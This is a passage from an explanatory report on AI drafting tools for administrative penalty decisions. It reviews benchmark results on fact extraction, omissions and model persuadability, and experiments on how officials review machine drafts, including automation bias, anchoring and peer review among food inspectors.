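| Identifying the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| Deciding the penalty | 55.9 | 50.8–67.8 |

GPT-5.5 extracted facts almost perfectly, but the next best model scored 84.1, so an authority that picks a cheaper model may get much less accurate extraction. Letting a model reason at length before it answers can also introduce errors. Extended reasoning lowered the extraction score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 64.8 to 16.5. In an air-pollution case, it stopped listing the evidence, began arguing that the firm had broken the law and added details that the file did not support. GPT-5.5 lost 3.9 points on the same task. A tool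 that first extracts the facts without extended reasoning and then reasons about them would avoid some of these errors.

A draft can also get every fact right and still misdescribe the case. The Polish jury found GPT-4.1's facts generally accurate, but the model based part of its judgment on a legal problem that was not in the case. An official who checked that draft against the file line by line might not notice the error.

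### Facts that the draft leaves out

Omissions are the hardest errors to score. Suppose the bakery file contains four relevant facts: which room the inspector measured, when she measured it, the reading of 9 degrees and the defrosting. If the draft includes the first three and omits the fourth, its precision is 100 percent because everything it says is correct, but its recall is only 75 percent. Nobody can calculate recall without reading the whole file and listing the relevant facts. Experts may disagree about that list, because a fact that doesn't affect whether there was an offence can still affect the size of the fine. A recall of 75 percent also sounds good, even though the omitted fact may decide the case.

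The reference answer can have the same omission as the draft. For *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, researchers first reduced each case to a brief covering the firm, the violation, the time and place, the evidence, the monitoring results, the legal basis and the outcome. The brief has no separate heading for circumstances in the firm's favour. If the official who wrote the original decision ignored such a circumstance, the reference answer may omit it too, and a model that also omits it gets full marks.

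Automatic graders can miss omissions that a person would notice. The Polish jury criticised Bielik's judgment for not addressing key allegations, including those about the payment of the fee and the timing of the appeal. GPT-4o, which was given the correct analysis to grade against, scored the same judgment 85 out of 100. It also gave all three models 28 of 30 points for legal provisions, while the jury had given them zero. GPT-4o is an old model, but *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* also uses an AI grader for its open-ended tasks, with a reference answer and a marking scheme for each. Its scores for those tasks are therefore less certain than its scores for tasks with one right answer.

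Omissions are also the hardest errors for an official to spot, because a false statement is at least visible in the draft and can be questioned.

The scores for combining evidence and finding contradictions come closest in these tests to measuring omission, and they are the lowest in the table. In one farm wastewater case, the models had to consider whether the facility was running, where the inspectors took the sample and how they carried out a rapid test. Each of these could change what the measurement meant, as the defrosting did. A model that cannot connect such details to the measurement may leave them out. The scores are still an indirect measure of omission, because a model could include two contradictory facts in a draft without identifying the contradiction, and the official might then notice it.

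Facts can also be lost when a file is too long for a model and is summarised first. For *Judge AI*, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case, Posner and Saran wanted to give GPT-4o the full trial judgments, but these averaged about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in. They had it summarise the judgments first, and they acknowledge that the summaries may have lost important nuances. Newer models accept longer texts and may not need this step, but they can still overlook a line in a full file.

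A regulator could test for omissions by adding one favourable fact to each of 100 closed files, such as a note that the firm had already repaired the fault, and counting how many drafts mention the added fact. Because the testers know what they added, nobody has to agree on a complete list of relevant facts. They should put the fact where inspectors usually write such things, which may be in the margin of a form or under a photograph.

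### Choosing the measure

In the environmental test, the top five models usually identified the right type of penalty but did much worse at deciding the penalty itself. Deciding a penalty often involves discretion, and two different measures can both be lawful, so part of the gap may be legitimate disagreement. For the same reason, a high score might mean only that a model has learned what Chinese environmental authorities usually do, including any habit of punishing too harshly.

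Models can also be inconsistent from one run to the next, as Pesch noted. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a DeepSeek model approved or denied requests under written criteria. The researchers looked for close calls and found 65 requests that the model approved in some of four runs and denied in others. They then ran each request another 34 times. For 24 of the 65, the approval rate stayed between 25 and 75 percent, so the result depended heavily on which run the applicant got. The requests were deliberately difficult, and most cases in an office are probably easier. A drafting tool could identify close calls by running each case several times and reporting how often the outcome changed.

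The same experiment includes a useful check for tools that search past decisions. The researchers show the model similar cases, reverse the recorded outcomes and see whether its decision changes. An inspectorate could do this with its own archive. If reversing the old outcomes is enough to change a draft from a warning to a fine, the tool is copying past decisions more than applying the criteria, and it will copy past mistakes too.

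In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran used a simulated appeal to test whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, responds to the right considerations. They ran it 100 times on the same case, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the ruling supported it and in about three quarters of runs when the ruling opposed it. Sympathy for the defendant made no significant difference, although it had seemed to influence the human judges. In this respect, the model behaved more like law students who had decided the same case.

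Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is competent but formalistic, and tests on other models largely confirmed this. Ignoring sympathy was legally correct in this case, but the implications for penalties are less clear, because the law often requires officials to consider similar-looking factors, such as a firm's cooperation or past record. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, its output mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant, and the earlier ruling stopped affecting its decisions. An authority that adds "consider mitigating circumstances" to its prompt should therefore check that the model does so and that nothing else has changed. The high rate of upheld convictions is a possible warning for appeals, because it may reflect a tendency to confirm the first decision-maker's conclusion. But all 100 runs used the same case and the same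 old model, so they don't show how often a model would uphold decisions across different appeals.

### How the parties' arguments change the conclusion

A model's conclusion can also depend on who argues better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They chose split decisions because competent experts had disagreed on the right answer.

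Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups of various models, mostly from 2025, acted as judges. Each judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, and named a winner. The advocates argued for either side at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half as

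p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. A value of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won. Adding 0.5 to p gives the better advocate's win rate. Between the strongest and weakest advocates, that rate ranged from 63 percent to just over 90 percent, depending on the judge model.

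A second test swapped only the order of the parties and their arguments. This reversed the result in 11 to 58 percent of trials. Some models favoured the party listed first and others the party listed second, but many changed their answers without consistently favouring either position.

In a third test, the judge model first decided the case with no arguments, then received the same case with a single argument for the opposite side. The table shows how six of the judge models did in all three tests.

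| Judge model | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order changes | Result changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

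GPT-5-nano's results in the last two columns suggest that it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one and often answered more or less at random, although it seems the least persuadable in the first column. The large commercial models were steadier, probably because their answers rested on their own analysis of the case. The DeepSeek and Qwen models changed their conclusions far more readily after a single argument. Authorities that want to keep files on their own computers often prefer downloadable models like these.

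Some persuadability is desirable, and the content of the arguments did matter. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without one in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But the judge models also seemed to respond to things that people do not value. GPT-4o was the least persuasive advocate to the judge models, yet neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. Human opinion is not a firm standard either, since the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Suttle and Lillis did not test how easily experienced judges would change their minds.

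An inspection file holds mainly the inspector's account, so a tool that drafts from it before the baker replies is in much the same position as the models in the third test, which read only one side's version. Some models would then tend to find an offence whether or not the baker had a good answer. Even after the baker replies, the inspector has the advantage of writing reports for a living. A large company with a good lawyer or a better language model might have the advantage instead. This is an inference from appeals on difficult points of law, where the facts were already settled. The effect may be smaller where the rule is clear, and the models in this experiment did not have to decide disputed facts, such as whether staff were really defrosting a cold store.

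The result may also depend on how the tool handles the reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its conclusion in 11 percent of trials when it read the opposing argument afresh, but in 55 percent when the argument followed its own earlier answer in the same conversation. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its conclusion when the argument followed its own answer. An official who pastes the baker's letter beneath the first draft may therefore get a different result from one who starts again with the whole file. The tool could run the case twice from the start, once with the inspector's account first and once with the baker's first. If the two drafts propose different measures, the official should see both.

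### Why a general test score is a poor guide to official letters

An authority has to choose a model before it can test a drafting tool on its own cases, and general benchmarks are the obvious place to start. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. They scored factuality with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions, machine-translated from English. To score honesty, they wrote 530 prompts with problems such as a false premise or missing necessary information, and measured the share for which a model acknowledged the problem rather than simply answering.

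GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Samson and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning or reduced it as far as possible, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Honesty is arguably more relevant than factuality for a drafting tool, because an official can look up general knowledge but needs to learn from the draft that nobody recorded whether the thermometer worked. Similarly, the Polish team's system had to mark an allegation as undecidable if the case description lacked the necessary facts.

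The benchmark's writing tests are closer to an official's work, but still quite different from it. The simplification test had models rewrite difficult sentences in plainer Dutch, many of them from the city's own letters. Of the 31 models, 27 were in category 4 out of 5. The only model in category 5 was a small Dutch one in the lowest category for factuality, which suggests that a model can make sentences easier to read without being reliable on facts. The summarisation test used machine-translated news articles and a score that measures how closely a summary resembles a reference text. A summary that leaves out one short note about defrosting would still resemble the reference closely.

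In interviews in Amsterdam with 18 people involved in choosing models, even technical staff struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their own project, and some said they would pick the model with the highest one. Samson and colleagues recommend using their results to draw up a shortlist and then testing those models on the actual task. They did not test retrieval from an authority's own documents, which most drafting tools would depend on.

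### Between the test and the signature

The newest of these tests suggest that the best models have become fairly reliable at extracting facts and classifying penalties, but not at connecting evidence, finding contradictions or choosing a measure. More computing power did not reliably help. In the environmental test, GPT-5.5 scored 66.3 overall without extended reasoning and 65.9 with it, and a much smaller model beat it at combining evidence. Companies have released stronger models since July 2026, so these weaknesses may already be less serious. An authority that replaces its model should repeat its tests, including on tasks that the old model did well.

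Real inspection files are messier than test cases. The study in China anonymised and reorganised its material before giving it to any model, and the judges' cases in the persuadability study were summaries of at most five paragraphs. A real file may contain blurred photographs, two versions of the same form and an abbreviation that only one inspector uses. A model that can handle Polish procurement law or Chinese pollution rules may also never have been trained on a town's noise by-law, or may have been trained on the version from before the last amendment.

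The tests also assess drafts before officials review them, so a tool that scores better can still lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose one tool makes a serious error in 20 of 100 drafts, and officials who have learned to distrust it catch 18 of them, leaving two wrong decisions. A better tool makes a serious error in only 5 of 100, but its drafts are so good that officials have stopped opening the case file. They catch one error, leaving four wrong decisions.

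## Experiments on how people review machine advice and drafts

Experiments suggest that an official may stop opening the case file for more ordinary reasons than carelessness. People tend to follow a machine that is usually right, stay close to the first number or text they see, accept advice that fits their existing beliefs, and miss rare errors. Most of these experiments used scores, grades or warnings. Fewer asked people to edit a complete draft, which also requires noticing what is missing.

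### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias leads to two types of error. An official makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong suggestion, such as doubling the bakery's fine. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a problem, such as the missing note about defrosting, because the machine did not point it out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare workers, reviews earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on such tools, while having to answer for their decisions made them less reliant. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

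Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or text on a later judgement, even when the first is irrelevant. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a 2001 study by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich of 167 US federal magistrate judges. In one part, the judges decided how much compensation to award a man with severe injuries. Some first had to rule on a plainly meritless request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the others' average of $1,249,000.

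A proposed fine could have the same effect. An official who would have chosen 800 euros on her own might reduce the tool's proposed 3,000 to 2,000 and think she has been lenient. Her edit would look like independent review, even though the draft had led her to more than double the fine.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes. In a 2023 experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when they matched the officers' professional judgement. An official who thinks small bakeries are usually dirty may accept a reading of 9 degrees from a bakery but check the same reading from a hotel kitchen she admires. Officials would then miss the tool's errors more often for some businesses than for others.

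Rare errors are also harder to find. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An official who reviews drafts faces a similar problem, although reading a decision is different from scanning an image. If she signs 20 drafts a week and one draft in 100 has a serious error, she will encounter one about every five weeks. If she misses it, she may never find out, and may come to believe that the drafts are always right.

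### When the advice is wrong or biased

The best-known experiments on automation bias in the public sector did not find it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about school teachers. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from a human expert. Those who read that it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

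The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. As in the first experiment, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as memories of the scandal do.

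These results partly contradict the fear that officials defer to machines, but the experiments compare advice from a machine with advice from a person, so a participant who would follow a wrong prediction from either one shows no automation bias. The baker is no better off if the official would have accepted the same mistake from a colleague. In many offices, though, a head of department already signs drafts that inspectors write, so some of the risk predates the software.

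The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

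In one group, 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. These findings support Ben Green's criticism that laws requiring human oversight rely on people for a task they often do badly.

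However, the professionals often rejected the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But biased advice can do harm even if people often reject it, because it shifts the choices it does change in the same direction. An authority whose officials overrule a tool in 40 percent of cases should not assume that they are overruling it in the right cases.

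Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own discriminatory preferences. This conclusion is less certain, because those preferences had about the same influence when people used either model as when they used none.

A University of Washington experiment, reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found a much stronger effect. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and four had equal qualifications. When the simulated AI was severely biased towards one racial group, participants favoured that group in up to about 90 percent of cases. One likely reason for the difference from the European result is that the equal qualifications gave participants little basis for disagreeing with the advice. Officials are in a similar position when a warning, an order and a fine would all be lawful, so a draft may have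 the most influence where the law gives them the most discretion.

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

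*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection workers decided which of 4,681 cases to investigate, with or without an algorithm's help. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent and also reduced surveillance of Black children. Workers with access shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, and did not follow the algorithm mechanically.

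In both settings, the workers had information besides the score. The inspector who visited the bakery would too, but her head of department would have to open the file to get it.

### What changes when the reviewer receives a draft

An official given a risk score still has to write her own reasons, but a draft supplies them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reading the output cannot be enough, even in principle, because a reviewer can find a missing fact or legal authority only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

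For a short inspection file, redoing the work may take only a few minutes. The head of department could read the inspector's notes, list the facts that matter and check whether the draft mentions them. Doing the same for a 900-page file would use up most of the time the tool saved. The argument is therefore strongest for the long files where Pesch expects drafting tools to save the most time.

A draft may also change what its editor thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. An official who edits a draft arguing for a fine may likewise become more convinced that the fine is justified. The effect could be smaller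 for an official who has evidence to consider and a legal rule to apply, since the participants were writing about a broad question of opinion.

Experiments with lawyers' tasks also show substantial benefits. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal assignments with an OpenAI reasoning model, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools generally improved the students' work and made them faster. The reasoning model led to deeper analysis but also to some invented material in the finished work. Work done with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

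The students could edit the model's text before handing it in, but the invented material remained. However, reviewers graded whole assignments, and most of the assignments improved. If an authority issues 100 decisions, better analysis in 99 of them matters to those businesses but does not excuse an invented section in the other one.

The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges in the first group sent about 212 more prompts each than those in the third, while judges in the second sent about 25 more.

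Courts with more of these specially trained judges resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, about 20 percent, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average. The appeal rate fell slightly, and judges did not report working longer hours.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the trial, without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59 percent of pairs for the specially trained judges and 42 percent for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers each labelled 90 pairs to check that the model's ratings were sensible.

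This is strong evidence that an assistant can speed up courts without making the written opinions look worse. It is weaker evidence about whether the decisions were right, because a grader who reads only the opinion cannot tell if it leaves out a witness. Appeals might reveal such mistakes, but reversals in Pakistan's higher courts can take years, and the court records cover only one year-end after the training.

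The judges also used the assistant differently from an inspector who receives a finished penalty notice. Their training encouraged them to use it for improving and summarising text, and discouraged open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. They had less reason to ask it for a complete judgment. An inspectorate that wants similar results should consider limiting its tool to similar tasks, at least for difficult cases.

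### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

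Ofsted's design already has inspectors enter an overall judgement first. In the bakery case, the official should also write down the main facts, the rule and the measure she has in mind. Two or three lines might be enough. If the draft omits the defrosting or proposes a much larger fine, she can see the difference immediately.

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested small barriers, such as an extra button people had to click to see a model's answer to a question. Participants consulted the model less often, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also changed how they used it on topics where there was no barrier. A pop-up with the question "Have you checked this draft?" is likely to be even less useful, because an official can click it away without opening anything.

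Better access to the sources looks more promising, but its effect depends on how people use them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers judge whether factual claims were true. Some read passages from a search engine and others read a language model's explanation. The two groups were similarly accurate, and the explanations were faster to read. But people relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing people both the passages and the explanations brought no improvement over the passages alone.

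The same experiment tested a version of listing counter-evidence, in which the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance on wrong explanations but did not significantly outperform search results. An official might therefore gain more from the inspector's original notes than from a machine-written paragraph headed "Arguments for the bakery". The paragraph could still remind her to look for a cause of the high temperature, provided the tool had not lost the note.

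Highlighting is another way to keep reviewers close to the evidence. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI summaries and others with AI highlighting in the original text. Highlighting reduced completion time by about 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, whereas summaries brought no measurable improvement. In an inspection file, highlighting also leaves an unmarked note about defrosting on the page, where a reviewer might skip it but could still see it.

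Checklists are popular because they are cheap, but they do not always work. Ho, Sherman and Wyman studied food inspections in King County, Washington, after the health department put some items on a checklist and left inspectors to remember others. They found that the checklist had no detectable effect on which violations inspectors cited. Items such as "facts checked" and "law checked" might be just as ineffective for officials who sign drafts. Having the official enter the page number of the note that supports each finding would be better, although this would not reveal omissions.

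No comparable experiment establishes how many drafts an official can review in a day, but indirect evidence supports limiting the number. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* analyses thousands of American food inspections and finds that inspectors cite fewer violations the longer they have already spent inspecting that day. They also cite more violations after visiting a business with poor compliance. Reviewing drafts is different from inspecting premises, but an authority that gives an official 60 drafts a day would need a good reason to think the last draft gets as much attention as the first.

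Software can also check human work. The US Social Security Administration uses AI to help flag potential errors in disability benefit decisions (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). An official who writes the decision before the software checks it has to consult the file herself and cannot anchor on a machine's draft. This approach saves much less writing time, and false alarms can become tiresome, but it may be safer for closures and other severe measures.

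### How often inspectors disagree without AI

One of the best measurements of ordinary inspection work also comes from King County. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to more than four months of peer review. One day a week, pairs of inspectors visited the same premises, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60 percent of the time. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors cited major items differently even when they saw identical conditions and agreed on the risks to food.

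The 60 percent disagreement rate is the share of inspections in which two inspectors differed on at least one item, not the share of their judgments that were wrong. If an inspection covered 20 items and the inspectors had an independent 4.5 percent chance of differing on each, they would disagree on at least one item in about 60 percent of inspections. Even one difference can matter, because a single item can decide whether a business is fined.

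Decisions also vary widely between officials at other agencies. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors whose detection rates for violations ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 60 percent. Among New York immigration judges with more than 100 asylum cases, one granted 6 percent of applications and another 91 percent. In New York City, some food inspectors averaged 15 violation points and others 50, when 28 points meant failure.

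Peer review reduced this variation in King County. It also led staff to detect and score 17 to 19 percent more violations across more than 28,000 inspections that they carried out on their own. The increase may not mean that inspections became more accurate, because inspectors can become too strict. But the discussions helped the county identify unclear rules, write guidance and train its staff. Substantial differences remained, and the county kept peer review as a monthly or bimonthly exercise.

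A drafting tool cannot fix disagreements over what an inspector saw. If one inspector records 9 degrees as a serious violation and another gives advice and leaves, the tool will write two polished reports that treat the same bakery differently. The consistent wording may make the difference harder to notice. A tool might help more with later steps, for example by showing how the authority dealt with similar violations.

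A simple formula can compare a drafting tool with this human baseline. Let E be the number of drafts with a serious error per 100, c the share of those errors that officials correct, and s the share of sound drafts that they spoil. The number of wrong decisions per 100 is then

E × (1 − c) + (100 − E) × s.

Suppose officials make a serious error in 12 of 100 decisions when they write alone, and a tool makes a serious error in 10 of 100 drafts. Officials reviewing the drafts correct 40 percent of these errors but introduce serious errors into 2 percent of the sound drafts. This leaves 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 wrong decisions per 100, fewer than the 12 without the tool, even though the officials missed most of the tool's errors. If the tool instead made 15 errors and officials corrected only 10 percent of them, about 15 decisions would be wrong, which is worse for the public than having officials write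 alone.

The numbers are invented, and the formula treats all errors as equally harmful. A tool's errors may also be more concentrated, since one faulty prompt can harm every business in the country. But the authority can correct a prompt in an afternoon, whereas King County needed months of joint visits to make its inspectors' judgments more consistent.

### Officials who know the law and sign their names

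Most of these experiments differ from work in an inspectorate in ways that probably matter. The online workers were not risking their careers, the professionals in Italy and Germany had only a few euros at stake, and neither group had to defend its choices to a tribunal. An official also knows the law better than most participants and can recognise a rule that looks out of place, which would help with section 21 but not with the defrosting.

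A signature may improve the official's review if she expects someone to ask about it. The earlier research on accountability supports this, as does the fact that hotline workers overruled wrong scores. But consequences can distort what officials report. After King County began displaying ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, and Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made them less strict. An official who fears an appeal may similarly choose a milder measure without examining the evidence more carefully.

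Loyalty to the employer may weaken review too. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European study, participants saw themselves as representing their company and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer instructions on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Many officials lack this feedback, because a business that pays a wrongful fine without appealing looks the same in the authority's records as one that was fined correctly.

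People may check AI output more often after encountering errors in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. The survey does not prove that exposure made them careful, because the students described their own habits and careful students are more likely to discover fabrications.

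Testing officials on their own files would be more informative. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and measured how far the experts corrected it. An inspectorate could adapt this method by giving officials closed cases with drafts that contain known errors, including a missing fact in the business's favour, and having other officials decide the same cases without a draft. It would then learn how many errors its officials catch and how many they make on their own.

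## Pilots, interviews and surveys on how officials' work changes

A short experiment can measure whether an official catches a planted error, but not how two years of editing drafts would change her job. Scholars of public administration were studying how automation changes officials' work long before language models. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines as computers took over the work. They argued that discretion had moved to the people who designed the software.

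### From the counter to the system designer

Officials in the Dutch student grants office once knew many applicants personally and had much freedom in their decisions. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes decided against students he saw arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis call this a street-level bureaucracy, after Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal with people directly and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions.

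The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. Bovens and Zouridis use the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for an office like this, where staff work through a screen. From 1986 staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided, so a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Once applicants could enter their own data, the office began to turn into a "system-level bureaucracy", where staff maintain the software, manage production or answer questions and complaints.

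The designers of such a system make choices that officials used to make, such as how to define a vague term. These choices can be wrong. A Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance software. But Bovens and Zouridis also point out that with software, decisions no longer depend on what an official happens to notice, such as whether an applicant owns a car. They cite research in similar agencies, which found that decisions were of much better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them.

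Drafting tools fit this account only partly. The older systems suited laws with an if/then structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast. A language model can also write about rules that tell an official to weigh several interests, so it can be used for work that the older software could not handle. The official formally keeps all her discretion, but in practice she may end up like the grants officer of the early 1980s, accepting or rejecting a proposal, except that hers comes with a page of persuasive reasons.

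Designers also have less control, because they have to test a prompt to see what it will do, whereas a programmer can work out from a decision tree what it will do in any case. Some of the discretion is therefore no longer exercised by any person, because the draft depends on patterns the model learned in training. Managers and politicians may also intervene. *Why Generative Artificial Intelligence Does Not Survive First Contact with Bureaucracy* (Kuika Watat, Jonathan and Zhang, 2025) found that generative AI moved discretion up to political leaders, who filtered its output to suit their strategy, and down to technical staff, who adjusted its conclusions under pressure.

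### Policy choices in prompts and training data

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) reviews impact assessments, in which government departments estimate the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Its staff have built a master prompt that drafts opinions in the committee's style. If the prompt is too critical, the drafts contain objections to everything, and if it is too lenient, they miss real gaps in the analysis. The committee says the useful range is narrow and varies with the quality of the assessment.

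An inspectorate drafting penalties rather than opinions like these would face the same problem. A few words in its prompt could determine how often a draft proposes a fine instead of a warning. Someone could change those words in a minute without telling anyone, whereas senior officials would normally approve a new penalty policy and might consult businesses first.

The choice of training documents also matters. The committee is considering using its archive of opinions, and has openly asked whether the system would learn its standards or just its house style. An inspectorate that did the same would have to decide which years to include, and that choice would affect how severe the drafts were. In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues trained a tool on questions that unemployment benefit officials had sent to claimants and employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*,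 2026). They used only claims handled by officials whom managers had named as among the most experienced. This was sensible, but it meant that managers had in effect chosen whose way of questioning people the tool would show to other officials.

Even professionals sometimes disagree on what the tool should look for. The Canadian child welfare study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested a small language model, Llama 3.1, on 6,031 casenotes from 100 families. The model classified each note by whether it indicated progress on an activity in the family's service plan, and a researcher labelled the same notes by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.60 for short cases and 0.40 for cases lasting between about eight months and a year. In those longer cases, the model wrongly marked 47 percent of the irrelevant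 notes as relevant.

Some of these errors had technical causes. For example, the researchers had removed names, so the model could not always tell which parent a note was about. A newer model might do much better. But other notes were hard for people too. One family's plan called for a mediator to settle custody and access, but the caseworker reluctantly arranged visits between the hostile parents herself. Managers might say that this was outside her job and did not count as progress on the plan, while caseworkers might say that it did because helping with such things builds trust.

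The study concludes that tools of this kind should be required to give human discretion a central role, meaning expertise, value judgements and practical rules of thumb. People could exercise this discretion by labelling cases or by overseeing the tool's design and use. The argument is strong for disputes like the one about the mediator, because even a more accurate model would have to follow somebody's definition of progress. It is weaker as a reason for people to do every task themselves, because caseworkers also disagree with each other, and the practitioners on the research team saw value in a tool that could show how a case was developing.

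### Summaries of asylum interviews

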